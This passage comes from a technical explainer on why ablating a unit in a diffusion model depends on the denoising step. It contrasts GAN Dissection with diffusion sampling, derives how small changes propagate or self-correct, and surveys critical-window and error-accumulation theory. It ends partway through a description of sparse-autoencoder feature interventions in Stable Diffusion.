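# Why a Unit's Effect in a Diffusion Model Depends on the Denoising Step

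## What does ablating a unit show in a GAN, and why is a diffusion model different?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models are neural networks that turn random numbers into images. A typical layer in either kind of network outputs a stack of small grids, called channels, whose numbers show how strongly the layer responds at each place in the image. A unit is one such channel, or one neuron in a layer that has no grid. To learn what a unit does, researchers often ablate it, which means forcing its activation to zero or some neutral value. They then run the network again on the same random input and compare the two images.

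In a GAN this comparison is fairly direct, because the network runs once per image. A diffusion model runs the same network tens or hundreds of times per image, and each run takes the previous run's output as input. The outcome of an ablation depends on which runs it is applied to, on the random numbers, and on the rule that connects one run to the next. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) ranks diffusion models as the state of the art across many generative tasks, so this harder case also matters more in practice.

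### Ablation in a GAN

A GAN has two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. It is a function $G$ that maps a vector $z$ of random numbers to an image $x = G(z)$.

Cutting a GAN's generator at a layer splits it into two functions, $r = h(z)$ and $x = f(r)$, where $r$ is the full set of activations at that layer. Because $r$ completely determines the image, an experimenter can change one channel of $r$, leave the others alone, run $f$ once, and attribute the whole difference between the resulting image and the original to that change.

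In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues based a two-stage procedure on this property. They studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of churches, kitchens, living rooms, conference rooms and other scenes.

The first stage matches units to object classes. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to, marks the pixels of class $c$ in the generated image; call that mask $s_c(x)$. The unit's own grid, enlarged to the size of the image and cut off at a threshold $t$, gives a second mask. The score is the overlap of the two masks divided by their union, with both averaged over many random vectors:

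$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\wedge s_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\vee s_c(x)|}$$

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints, with a score of 0.34. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. Units in different layers match different things. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours.

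A good match is still only a correlation. The second stage tests for cause by forcing a set of units $U$ off and on at image positions $P$. Ablation sets them to zero and gives an image $x_a$. Insertion sets them to a constant $k$, the mean activation of those units at places where the class appears, and gives an image $x_i$. All other activations in the layer keep their values. The average causal effect of the units on the class is

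$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The effect of a set of units on a class is how much more of that class the image contains when the units are forced on than when they are forced off, averaged over random vectors and positions. The comparison does not use the untouched image. Bau and colleagues divide the segmentation by how often the class ordinarily appears, so that doors and walls are comparable.

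Objects tend to depend on several units at once, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, too many to search. The procedure instead gives each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. It adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent to maximise the average causal effect, with a penalty on their overall size, and keeps the 20 units with the largest coefficients.

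In a generator of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of the pixels showing that object, measured over 1,000 generated images. Switching off the 20 units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that an object is harder to remove when the training data leave less choice about including it, since a conference room practically always has chairs. It could also be that more than 20 units carry information about tables, and the remaining ones are enough to draw a small table.

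A different experiment in the same work included a control for whether the effect is specific to the chosen units. The researchers hand-picked 20 units that activated on visible defects and ablated them. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs (lower is better), fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short restatement by the same team (Bau, Zhu and colleagues), reports the same pattern with different figures. There, the distance was 52.87 before ablation, 32.11 after ablating the chosen units and 52.27 after ablating random ones.

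Even in a GAN, a unit's effect depends on its context and on what the later layers do with it. When the team inserted 20 "door" units at single positions in church scenes, always at the same fixed value, doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, but not in trees or sky. The change grew from layer 4 to a peak at layer 12, and its effect at the last layers was weaker where the surroundings were trees or sky. But the later layers are fixed, the signal passes through them only once, and no new random numbers enter on the way.

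### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image $y$, adds random Gaussian noise $n$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, and adjusts a network $D$, the denoiser, to recover the original. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the objective as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(y+n,\sigma)-y\|^2$$

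separately at every noise level. One network serves all of these levels, so it needs to receive the level as an input. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, describe the usual arrangement: the network takes the noisy image together with a learned encoding of the timestep, a number that stands for the noise level. A text prompt or class label can enter as a further input.

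The output $D(x,\sigma)$ is the clean prediction, the network's estimate of the finished image given the noisy image $x$. Many models output an estimate of the noise instead. That estimate equals $(x - D)/\sigma$, so each can be computed from the other.

At high noise, the clean prediction is a blend of many possible images rather than a plausible image. A very noisy input is compatible with many originals, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which an "image" is a single number and only two images exist, −1 and +1, equally common. The best possible denoiser is then $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $\sigma = 3$ and a noisy value of 2, it returns 0.22, which is close to neither image. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a noisy value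 of 0.8, it returns 0.997, which is very close to +1. For photographs, the same averaging produces a blur, and Karras and colleagues show that the ideal output approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise grows.

For this reason generation proceeds in steps. It begins with a state $x$ that is pure noise at the highest level, and moves down a list of falling noise levels that ends at zero. At each step the denoiser runs, and a rule, the sampler, combines its output with the current state to make the next, less noisy state. The simplest deterministic rule, for a step from noise level $\sigma$ to a lower level $\sigma'$, is

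$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right) D(x,\sigma)$$

The formula follows from a differential equation. With the noise level $\sigma$ as the time variable, the path from noise to image obeys $dx/d\sigma = (x - D(x,\sigma))/\sigma$. Holding the right-hand side constant over the step from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ gives the new state $x + (\sigma'-\sigma)(x-D)/\sigma$, and collecting the terms in $x$ and $D$ gives the formula. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) identify it as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), one of the most widely used samplers, for the case where adding noise doesn't rescale the image. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise. If the scaling factor is $\alpha$ before the step and $\alpha'$ after it, the weight on $D$ becomes $\alpha' - \alpha\sigma'/\sigma$.

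The state moves in a straight line part of the way towards the current clean prediction. The denoiser then runs again from the new position, and the prediction shifts a little. How far the state moves depends on the spacing of the noise levels. If they are evenly spaced, as in the version that Buchanan and colleagues derive, the weight on the clean prediction is one divided by the number of steps left. In a 50-step run, that is 2% at the first step, 4% with 25 steps to go, and 100% at the last, where the old state drops out and the clean prediction becomes the finished image. Other spacings give quite different weights. The uneven schedule that Karras and colleagues recommend starts at a noise level of 80 and, in an 18-step run, drops to about 58 at the first step. Under the same update rule, that step would put 28% of the weight on the clean prediction.

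Practical samplers differ from this formula in ways that matter for ablation. Some add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise no longer determines the image. Karras and colleagues' preferred deterministic sampler runs the denoiser twice in every step except the last, using the second run to correct the direction, so an ablation "at one step" could cover one run or both. Multistep samplers save computation by reusing denoiser outputs from previous steps, as Lai and colleagues explain. These samplers therefore use an altered output directly in later steps, even if the experimenter has already restored the unit.

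Guidance adds another network run. To strengthen the influence of a prompt, the sampler runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$D_{\text{guided}} = D_{\text{unprompted}} + w\,(D_{\text{prompted}} - D_{\text{unprompted}}), \qquad w > 1$$

Suppose that ablating a unit shifts both outputs by the same amount $d$. Ablating the unit in both runs then shifts the guided output by $d$, whatever the value of $w$, while ablating it only in the prompted run shifts the guided output by $wd$. Unless we know which runs an experiment altered, the size of the unit's effect is uncertain by a factor of $w$.

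In latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, the state $x$ is a compressed code for the image, and a separate decoder turns the final state into pixels. The update works the same way.

### One question becomes many

A channel in a GAN has one activation per position for each image, while a channel in a diffusion model's denoiser has 100 in a 50-step run with guidance. The weights stay the same throughout the run, but the timestep input and the image state change, with the state going from noise to a nearly finished picture. The 100 activations are not independent, because each step's output is the next step's input. Lakhani and colleagues, who reviewed 81 studies, attribute the distinctive difficulty of interpreting diffusion models to this iterative and often random process, which raises the question of when, and not only where, an image's content takes shape.

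A description of what a unit does in a diffusion model must therefore specify the denoising steps. A *single-step intervention* ablates or inserts the unit at only one step. A *window intervention* does so over a run of consecutive steps. An *all-step intervention* does so at every step, which for ablation amounts to deleting the unit from the model. A 50-step sampler has 1,275 possible runs of consecutive steps, including single steps and the full run. A four-step sampler, as used with some distilled models, has ten.

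Ablating a unit at every step shows what the model produces without it, but not when the unit mattered. Ablating it at a single step shows whether it matters at that step, but the unit is active again at the next step, where it operates on a state that lacks its earlier contribution. The single-step effects don't necessarily add up to the all-step effect, because from the second step onwards the network receives different states in an all-step ablation than in a normal run. Removing the unit at step 30 of an all-step ablation can therefore have a different effect from removing it only at step 30.

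The place of measurement matters as well. The *immediate effect* of a single-step intervention is the change in the state right after that step. The *final effect* is the change in the finished image. Both compare the altered run with a normal run from the same noise seed, the number that fixes all the random draws. With the update above, the immediate effect has a simple form. If the ablation changes the clean prediction from $D$ to $\tilde D$, the next state changes by

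$$\Delta x' = \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)(\tilde D - D)$$

So the immediate effect depends partly on the size of the step, which has nothing to do with the unit. This dependence is stronger for a network that outputs noise estimates. A shift of $\Delta F$ in the output moves the next state by $(\sigma - \sigma')\,\Delta F$ in size. On the 18-step schedule described earlier, that is about 22 times $\Delta F$ at the first step and 0.002 times $\Delta F$ at the last. Much of the gap reflects the scale of the state itself, which starts out with noise of size 80. Even so, ranking steps by their raw immediate effect would partly rank them by size.

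The remaining denoising steps separate the immediate effect from the final one, and they can shrink the change (self-correction) or enlarge it (amplification). The two effects are the same only at the last step, where $\sigma' = 0$. Ablating a unit at that step resembles ablating one in a GAN, because a single pass turns the altered activations into the finished image. The difference is that the state entering that pass already contains almost the whole picture.

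Other parts of the GAN procedure also don't carry over directly to a diffusion model. The insertion constant $k$ is a unit's mean activation, which may differ considerably between high and low noise, so the experimenter has to choose a step at which to measure it. The segmentation network needs a recognisable image, but at an early step it could only work on the model's blurry prediction of the clean image. Bau and colleagues found that unrealistic images cause segmentation errors, such as spurious detections of sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN. The average causal effect is an average over random vectors and positions, with no term for the step. Averaging over steps as well would give a single number, but a unit with a weak effect throughout could get the same number as one with a strong effect at a few steps.

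### A warning about timestep numbers

Papers number the denoising steps in opposite directions. Lakhani and colleagues follow the common convention in which $x_T$ is pure noise and $x_0$ is the image, so the numbers fall during generation. Karras and colleagues start from noise $x_0$ and finish at the image $x_N$. A single paper can use both directions. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) defines its noisy state as $x_t = t\,x_0 + (1-t)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, which puts the clean image at $t = 1$, but then begins sampling from $x_1$ as pure noise. A unit that matters at $t = 0.9$ could therefore matter near the start or the end of generation, depending on the convention.

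Step numbers are also ambiguous because many models train on 1,000 discrete noise levels but generate with far fewer steps. "Step 20" may mean the timestep the network receives or the sampler's twentieth step. Using the ratio of noise to signal avoids both ambiguities. An early step then has high noise and comes near the start of generation, while a late step has low noise and comes near the end, whichever way the timesteps are numbered.

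## How does a change made at one denoising step reach the final image?

Later denoising steps can change both the size and the direction of an ablation's immediate effect before it reaches the final image. When the effect is small, the relation between the immediate and final effects follows from the update formula.

### The first-order rule

Write $r$ for $\sigma'/\sigma$, the share of the noise that remains after a step. The deterministic update is then $x' = r\,x + (1-r)\,D(x,\sigma)$. Suppose that the state entering the step is already off by a small amount $\delta x$ because of an earlier ablation, and that ablating the unit at this step shifts the clean prediction by $\delta D$. The altered input shifts the prediction as well, by $J\,\delta x$. Here $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Putting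 both shifts into the update and subtracting the normal run gives

$$\delta x' = [\,r I + (1-r)J\,]\,\delta x + (1-r)\,\delta D$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rule is first-order, meaning that it leaves out products of small quantities.

At the first ablated step $\delta x$ is zero, and what remains is the immediate effect, $(1-r)\,\delta D$. At later steps with the unit active again, $\delta D$ is zero, and the matrix in brackets multiplies whatever change arrives. If $M_i$ is that matrix at step $i$ of an $N$-step run, the change in the finished image is

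$$\delta x_{\text{final}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_N M_{N-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,(1-r_i)\,\delta D_i$$

To first order, the effect of ablating a unit at several steps equals the sum of the effects of ablating it at each step alone. If the measured effects don't add up this way, the changes were too large for the first-order approximation to hold.

Research on other small errors uses the same rule. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (Zhong, Yan and Zhang, 2025) derives it for models that save computation by storing numbers at low precision or reusing old activations, both of which shift the denoiser's output a little. The paper's printed sum multiplies over the steps before each error, but its recursion requires the steps after it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a continuous-time version to predict how generated samples move when the target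 distribution changes. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) writes the rule for a general sampling update followed by a general output map, which for a latent model could include the decoder.

A step from $\sigma = 3$ to $2.7$ gives the ablation a weight $1-r$ of 10%. If the sampler covers the same range in two steps, stopping at 2.85 on the way, the weights are 5% and 5.3%. A single-step ablation therefore carries about half the weight on the finer schedule, even if the unit has the same effect on the clean prediction. The total weight over the range barely changes, from 10% to 10.3%, and it approaches $\ln(3/2.7)$, or 10.5%, as the steps become finer. So to be comparable across schedules, ablations have to cover the same range of noise levels rather than the same number of steps.

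What happens to the change afterwards depends on $J$. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that the denoiser only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. A change along that direction leaves the step multiplied by

$$r + (1-r)\lambda = 1 + (1-r)(\lambda - 1)$$

so it grows if $\lambda$ exceeds 1 and shrinks if $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $r = 0.9$, an eigenvalue of 2 gives a factor of 1.1 and an eigenvalue of 0.2 gives 0.92. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) splits the continuous-time equation into the same two parts, a contraction that is equal in all directions and an amplification through the Jacobian that depends on the direction.

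The eigenvalues have a concrete meaning for an ideal denoiser, as *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* shows. In the unscaled notation used here, the result is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the clean image along that direction, given the noisy state}}{\sigma^2}$$

A change grows in directions where the uncertainty about the clean image exceeds the noise level, and shrinks in directions where it is lower. A trained network follows this rule only approximately. Guidance makes the approximation worse, because the sampler follows the guided output, whose Jacobian combines the Jacobians of two predictions and exaggerates the difference between them.

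Because the factors differ between directions, a change's direction also shifts over the remaining steps. Suppose a change is spread evenly over 100 directions, and at each step its component in one direction grows by 10% while the other 99 components shrink by 10%. After 20 steps, the change has 68% of its original length, but the growing component accounts for 97% of its squared length. An ablation could therefore lose most of its immediate effect and still leave a clear difference of one particular kind in the final image.

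### One mode: every change shrinks

Two examples illustrate the rule with "images" that are single numbers. Both use the limit of many small steps, where the sampler follows the differential equation behind DDIM and a small change $\delta x$ obeys $d(\delta x)/d\sigma = (1-J)\,\delta x/\sigma$.

Let the clean numbers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The ideal denoiser is $D = s^2x/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so $J = s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, which is below 1 at every noise level above zero. Solving the equation from noise level $\sigma$ down to zero gives the retention, the size of the final change divided by the size of the immediate one:

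$$\text{retention} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

For $s = 1$, a change present at $\sigma = 3$ reaches the final image at 0.32 of its original size, one at $\sigma = 1$ at 0.71, and one at $\sigma = 0.1$ at almost full size. At high noise, the ideal denoiser gives the state little weight, so shifting the state barely changes the prediction. The following steps then replace most of the shifted state with that nearly unchanged prediction, which is the simplest form of self-correction.

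Coarser schedules remove more of the change. Going from $\sigma = 3$ to zero in ten equal steps leaves 0.28 of it, two equal steps leave 0.17, and a single step leaves 0.10.

Retention also depends on how the model scales its state. Models that shrink the image as they add noise often scale it so that unit-variance data keep a variance of 1. At $\sigma = 3$ the scaling factor is $1/\sqrt{10}$, so the same immediate change measures only 0.32 times as large, while the finished image stays the same. Retention therefore rises from 0.32 to exactly 1 for $s = 1$, and from 0.86 to 2.7 for $s = 5$. Identical pairs of images can thus show shrinkage in one experiment and growth in another, unless both experiments measure the immediate change on the same scale.

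### Two modes: changes on the dividing line grow

Now let the clean number come with equal probability from either of two Gaussians, centred at $-1$ and $+1$, each with standard deviation $s = 0.5$. With $v = s^2+\sigma^2$ for the variance of each mode after noise is added, the ideal denoiser is

$$D(x,\sigma) = \frac{s^2 x + \sigma^2 \tanh(x/v)}{v}$$

For $s = 0$ this becomes the $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ of the earlier example with only two possible images. The behaviour of a small change depends on where the state is. Well inside a mode the tanh is flat, $J$ is $s^2/v$ as for a single Gaussian, and a change at $\sigma = 1$ shrinks to 0.45. At $x = 0$, exactly on the dividing line, the tanh is steep and adds to the Jacobian:

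$$J(0) = \frac{s^2}{v}+\frac{\sigma^2}{v^2}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v}}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2}-\frac{1}{v}\right)\right]$$

For a change at $\sigma = 1$, the retention is 2.2. The change first shrinks by about 1% as the noise level falls to 0.87, then grows by a factor of 2.24 by the end. It grows only below 0.87 because $J(0)$ exceeds 1 only when $v$ is below 1, which here means a noise level below 0.87.

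*Score Shocks* (2026) derives the same threshold for two symmetric Gaussian modes at $\pm a$. The growth rate on the dividing line is $(a^2-\sigma_\tau^2)/\sigma_\tau^4$, where $\sigma_\tau^2$ corresponds to $v$, so it is positive only when the blurred modes are narrower than their distance from the line. Sharper modes allow much more growth. Halving $s$ to 0.25 raises the largest possible retention from 2.24 to about 450. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a worst-case bound, which allows large amplification for strongly multimodal data at low noise.

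With more than one dimension, a change grows only in certain directions. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) examines the midpoint between two modes and finds one positive and one negative eigenvalue in the linearised dynamics, which makes the midpoint a saddle. A state near the midpoint moves away from it along one direction and back towards it along the other. If an ablation shifted the state towards one of the modes, the shift would grow, while an equally large shift at right angles to the line between the modes would fade.

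Physicists describe the onset of this instability as symmetry breaking, like a ball that sits at the bottom of a valley until the floor rises into a ridge. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analysed a one-dimensional diffusion model and found that a single stable path splits into branches as the noise falls. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) reports that changes along the unstable directions grow exponentially just after the split, but only over short stretches of the trajectory.

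### Large changes end in the other mode

Few states lie exactly on the dividing line, and an ablation may move a state too far for a first-order rule to be accurate. In one dimension, we can find the exact effect because the deterministic flow keeps the distribution of states correct at every noise level and paths on a line cannot cross. A state larger than 73% of all states at $\sigma = 1$ therefore ends up larger than 73% of all finished numbers.

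In the two-mode example, a state of $x = 1$ at $\sigma = 1$ sits at that 73% mark and finishes at 0.95. If an ablation pushes the state down by 0.5, it finishes at 0.64, a final change of 0.31. A push of 1.5 takes it across the line to $-0.5$, and it finishes at $-0.64$, a final change of 1.60. Tripling the push therefore makes the final change about five times as large. On the far side of the line, the clean prediction points towards the other mode, so the later steps carry the state further into that mode instead of bringing it back. In an image model, the result could look like a good picture of something else, with no visible damage from the ablation.

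A small push can also do this if the state is close to the line. In the same example, a downward push of 0.1 sends a noise seed to the other mode if its state was between 0 and 0.1. The table gives the share of seeds that switch modes and the retention of very small changes.

| Noise level when the change occurs | Retention on the dividing line | Retention far from the line | Seeds that a push of 0.1 sends to the other mode |
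|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.71 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.2% |

The share of seeds that switch modes is largest near $\sigma = 0.87$, the noise level at which changes on the line begin to grow. At very high noise, a push of 0.1 is tiny compared with the spread of the states, and at low noise, few states are left near the line. The peak stands out more when the modes are sharper. With $s = 0.25$, the maximum is still 2.4%, but a push at the end switches fewer than 0.01% of seeds. Most pairs of images from an ablation at the critical noise level would show a small difference and a few would show a complete change of mode, so the average over seeds would not describe either group well.

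### Critical windows

Real images fall into many groups, and several teams have observed that a property such as the class or the background can appear within a short range of noise levels, called a critical window. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved that such windows exist for a broad family of distributions. In their thought experiment, they add noise to a finished image up to some level, and the model then denoises it. After a little noise the model returns nearly the same image, after a lot it returns something unrelated, and in between it returns an image that shares only some of the original's properties.

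In the theory, total variation distance measures how easily two sets of images can be told apart. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Above one noise level, noisy images of brown cats are practically indistinguishable from noisy images of cats in general. Below a second level, noisy images of cats are still clearly separate from noisy images of everything else. If the first level is lower than the second, adding noise to an image of a brown cat up to any level between them and then denoising it gives a random cat. During generation, the state at these levels already determines that the image will show a cat, but not that the cat will be brown.

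The 2024 proof assumed that each elementary group has a single well-behaved peak, and its error bound grew with the number of dimensions. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed both restrictions. Let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance such that the brown cats are within $\epsilon$ of all cats in total variation, and the cats at least $1-\epsilon^2$ from everything else. Then the denoised images are within

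$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

of the distribution of all cats, where $W$ is the ratio of non-cats to cats in the data.

The proof first uses the data-processing inequality, by which putting two sets of samples through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. So if noisy images of brown cats look like noisy images of cats in general, they still do after denoising. Second, if noisy images of cats hardly overlap with noisy images of anything else, an ideal denoising process that starts from one almost never produces a non-cat. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the two noise levels come in the wrong order, which Li and colleagues point out can happen.

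For two Gaussians with unit variance and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, they calculate the window explicitly. They measure noise by a time $t$ that shrinks the image by a factor $e^{-t}$, so that $\sigma = \sqrt{e^{2t}-1}$. The window in which the mode becomes fixed runs from

$$T_{\text{before}} = \ln\|\mu\| + \ln 2 + \ln\frac1\epsilon \quad\text{down to}\quad T_{\text{after}} = \ln\|\mu\| - \ln\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}$$

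Above $T_{\text{before}}$, denoising returns either mode, and below $T_{\text{after}}$ it returns the original one. The window between these two levels surrounds $t = \ln\|\mu\|$, the noise level at which small changes on the dividing line begin to grow. The window is narrow in the sense that its width does not depend on the number of dimensions or the distance between the modes. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 4.4 units wide, or a factor of about 78 in $\sigma$. $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are guaranteed limits, and the actual switch between them may be quicker.

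When groups contain smaller groups, each level has its own window. Li and Chen tested four one-dimensional clusters centred at $-15{,}100$, $-14{,}900$, $14{,}900$ and $15{,}100$. The leading term in their formulas for the window times is the logarithm of the distance, about 5.3 for neighbouring clusters and 10.3 for the two distant pairs. When they added noise up to a time between these values and then denoised, the sample returned to the same pair but not necessarily to the same cluster. Generation therefore determines the pair before the cluster. An early ablation could switch the pair, while a late one of similar size could only switch the cluster within a pair.

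Li and Chen also tried the procedure on 250 images of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, with 500 timesteps. A separate network, CLIP, labelled each result. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between timesteps 480 and 490, close to pure noise. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490, and on colour more gradually, between 450 and 470. In portraits of laboratory technicians, with 100 timesteps, agreement on gender dropped from over 80% to roughly 50% between timesteps 80 and 84. These are preliminary tests on a few prompts, and CLIP's labels may be wrong for unclear images.

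The theory requires clearly separate groups, and Li and Chen acknowledge that it doesn't cover continuous properties such as height, orientation or a gradual range of colours. It also assumes a perfect denoiser and random noise in every direction, whereas an ablation pushes the state in one direction and may push it further or less far than the noise would. So a critical window marks the noise levels at which a modest change can easily switch a property, but a given unit may have no effect there, and a strong enough push can switch the property later.

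### Do errors accumulate?

Several papers report that errors build up from step to step, which seems to contradict this self-correction. Some of the disagreement arises because some measurements capture only the worst case. Zhong and colleagues measured the spectral norm of each step's matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in any direction. They used a DDIM model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and averaged over 100 generated images. The norm was above 1 at every timestep, and they concluded that errors tend to accumulate exponentially.

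But the direction that one step stretches the most may be a direction that the next step shrinks. Consider two steps acting on a two-pixel image:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&1.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0\\0&0.88\end{pmatrix}$$

Although each matrix has a norm of 1.1, every possible change is smaller after both steps. The product of the norms, 1.21, is only an upper limit on how much a change can grow. Even if the same direction grew at every step, the effect of an ablation that shifts the state in other directions would still fade. The norms also depend on the scale of the state, and Zhong and colleagues use the form of DDIM that enlarges the image as the noise falls. On that scale, the single Gaussian with $s = 5$ also gives norms above 1, although changes to the unscaled state shrink.

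Their measurement therefore shows that some change could grow at each step, not that a typical change grows over the whole run. Their remedy refines each new state by running the denoiser once more, which reduces the measured errors. The proof that it limits errors to linear growth is less convincing, because the "constant" in the bound contains the error inherited from the previous step. The reliable way to test a particular ablation is to run the normal and altered versions to the end. Such experiments have found retention both below and above 1, including values of 0.30 and 1.38.

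Other papers on accumulation instead measure error in the whole distribution of generated images. In *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, Li and van der Schaar (2023) define the cumulative error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the distribution of the model's states and that of real images noised to the same level. The modular error is the mismatch that one step adds. Their theorem states that the cumulative error after a step is at least the earlier cumulative error plus the new modular error. They conclude that no step reduces the error it receives.

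The theorem rests on two strong assumptions: that the entropy (randomness) of the states never increases during generation, and that the network's output follows a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of its input. The second assumption leaves little room for later steps to respond to a faulty state. A more basic limitation is that the chain rule for KL divergence gives the opposite inequality without any assumptions, so the cumulative error is *at most* the earlier error plus the new one. If the theorem holds, the errors add up exactly; otherwise, they come to less than the sum. By this measure, new errors can accumulate, but no step can amplify an earlier one.

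Li and van der Schaar found that errors do rise in practice. They compared 1,000 generated states with 1,000 noised real images at each noise level, on CIFAR-10 and on 32×32 versions of ImageNet photographs. They measured the distance between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, because the KL divergence is impractical to compute. This distance grew rapidly towards the end of generation. Since every step adds its own error, we would expect it to grow even if each step passed on only part of the error it received. When they added the cumulative error to the training objective, the distance stayed almost constant across steps, and the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 improved from 3.61 to 2.93. The accumulation therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained, and isn't an inevitable result of running a denoiser many times.

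Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, question the standard theory more directly. That theory bounds the total variation error by roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the denoiser's typical error in the theory's units and $T$ is the length of the process. The factor $\sqrt{T}$ comes from comparing entire trajectories. They note that the bound can be too pessimistic because later steps may weaken early errors, and because two sets of trajectories can differ a great deal and still end in similar images.

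Their alternative follows one measurable property $f$ of the image at a time. Let $f_t(x)$ be its expected value in the finished image, given the noisy state $x$ at time $t$. The error in the average of $f$ is at most

$$2\varepsilon\int_0^T \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_t\|^2}\;dt + \varepsilon^2T$$

The gradient measures how strongly a small shift in the state affects the expected property. Its square, averaged over states and summed over all noise levels, can't exceed half the variance of $f$. This limits the property's total sensitivity, so if most of it falls within a critical window, small shifts at other steps have little effect.

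For data with a single well-connected mode, this improves the bound from $\sqrt T$ to a quantity that doesn't grow with $T$, apart from the small $\varepsilon^2T$ term. For data with separate groups, the improvement applies to properties that have the same average in every group, but errors in properties that distinguish the groups may still accumulate. This agrees with the two-mode example, where changes within a mode fade and changes between modes persist. But the result applies to samplers that add noise, and it is an average over many images, so it doesn't give the retention for a single seed.

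The error in the distribution and the change in an individual image can vary independently. Suppose an ablation mirrored every image, and the model generated left-facing and right-facing pictures equally often. Every image would change, but the distribution would stay the same, and so would the Fréchet inception distance that Bau and colleagues used to test units in a GAN. After a single-step ablation, the later steps are the same for the altered and normal runs. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence or total variation distance between the two collections of images can't increase from that point on, though two images from the same seed can still grow further apart at every step.

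## Which denoising steps control layout, style and detail?

If an image property becomes fixed within a critical window, a change made before the window should affect the finished image differently from the same change made after it. Several teams have tested this by altering a model's activations, prompt or guidance during only part of a run. The most direct evidence about internal activations comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

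### One feature with three effects

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) intervened on features instead of single units. A feature is a direction in activation space, so adding one changes many channels. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. The set had 5,120 directions, and the autoencoders could use 10 or 20 of them for each vector. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step DDIM run, on activations from 200,000 prompts.

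To label the features, they generated images from another 40,000 prompts and ran object detection and segmentation on the images. A feature received an object's name if the intersection of its active area and the object's mask, divided by their union, was above 0.5. The GAN work used the same measure of overlap.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid over successive layers and then enlarges it again. The interventions targeted a block at the network's narrowest point, where the activations form an 8×8 grid, during three windows of the schedule: early (the first 40%), middle (the next 40%) and late (the last 20%).

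One intervention tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to one quadrant of the image. If $a_{ij}$ is the update that the block contributes at grid position $(i,j)$, and $f_c$ are the features labelled with that object, the altered update is

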